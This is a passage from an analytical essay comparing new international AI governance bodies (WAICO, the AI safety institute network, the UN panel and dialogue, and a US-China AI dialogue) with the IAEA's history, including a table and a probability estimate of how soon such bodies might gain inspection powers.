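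China says it wants a "just and equitable" system of global governance. In Shanghai, Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times reads as a rebuke of American policy. So China supports global rules, but the organisation it has created to pursue them would not check Chinese developers.

Britain and France are in between. Both supported the UN's scientific panel, and each has hosted an AI summit. At the Paris summit in February 2025, France and China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States did not. Britain said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

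Washington objects less to dealing with Beijing directly. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Earlier official talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not become a regular series.

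The dialogue has no powers, but it includes the United States and China, whose companies make nearly all frontier AI. Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union also preceded general IAEA inspection, but both countries already belonged to an agency that could carry it out.

### Strength at founding and now

| Body | Legal authority | Coverage | Resources | Change by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
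| Institute network (2024) | None; access depends on developers or national law | Ten founding members, including the United States; not China | National institutes' staff and money | More joint testing, narrower name, no new authority |
| UN panel and Dialogue (2025) | Reports and discussion | All UN members | 40 experts; periodic meetings | Both have begun work; no new authority |
| WAICO (2026) | Coordination, training and standards; no verification | 29 signatories at first, including China; not the United States | Members' contributions, on a scale still to be set; donations | 38 signatories; no new authority |
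| US–China dialogue (2026) | None | The two leading AI powers | Officials' time | Too new to judge |

The growth so far is in membership and activity. WAICO gained nine signatories, almost a third more, in about four months. But a body that requires little of its members tends to attract them easily, so this growth is weak evidence that they would accept inspection. The Business Times argues that WAICO does not need authority to shape how countries use AI. That may be true of standards, since countries that adopt Chinese systems will tend to follow the rules built into them, but a country can use a common standard for years without anyone checking what its developers are training.

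### Two or three years is too short a test

An observer judging the IAEA in the summer of 1960, three years after it began, would have wrongly forecast stagnation, but the same forecast would have been correct for the Biological Weapons Convention after three years.

A calculation shows how little a short wait can reveal. Take two of the yearly chances of gaining inspection powers used earlier, 1 in 15 and 1 in 69. The chance of seeing no growth in three years is:

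- at 1 in 15: (14/15)³ = 81%
- at 1 in 69: (68/69)³ = 96%

An observer who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.81), or 54%. Raising that to 90% would take about 40 years without any growth. The network is two years old and WAICO only a few months old, so their lack of new powers is almost no evidence about whether they will get any.

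The founding documents give none of the new AI bodies inspection rights to use later, which the IAEA had, or a target date for a stronger agreement, which the ozone negotiators had. A new treaty could still give these bodies powers, but it could also give those powers to a body founded later.

### Rival bodies

WAICO has a competitor of sorts in Pax Silica, an American-led group that protects the supply of semiconductors and computing equipment. LB.ua reports that 35 states backed a separate American-sponsored statement on AI in June 2026. The IAEA's bargain of benefits in return for inspection would be hard to repeat under this arrangement, because China's organisation offers training and technology while the American group deals with the advanced chips that governments could most easily withhold from states that refuse inspection.

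Competition for members may also keep obligations low. If one body asked for inspections, a reluctant government could join the other and cite its milder standards, a tactic Shaffer and Pollack describe. Lock-in would also make common standards harder to adopt later.

Euratom's experience with the IAEA suggests that rival systems can be connected, but it took nearly two decades even though both organisations had inspectors and accounts to compare. The AI bodies have much less to reconcile at present, so aligning their testing methods would be easiest now. WAICO's agreement provides for convergence with the UN's work and is open to every state, and its members can also take part in the UN Dialogue.

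The United States and China could also bypass all these bodies and create a new inspectorate if they ever agreed on one, as governments did for the nuclear test ban in 1996. But their rivalry has already deprived them of the IAEA's main advantage in 1968, which was that it had trained inspectors and both leading powers on its governing board. WAICO includes China but not the United States, the institute network includes the United States but not China, and neither has inspectors.
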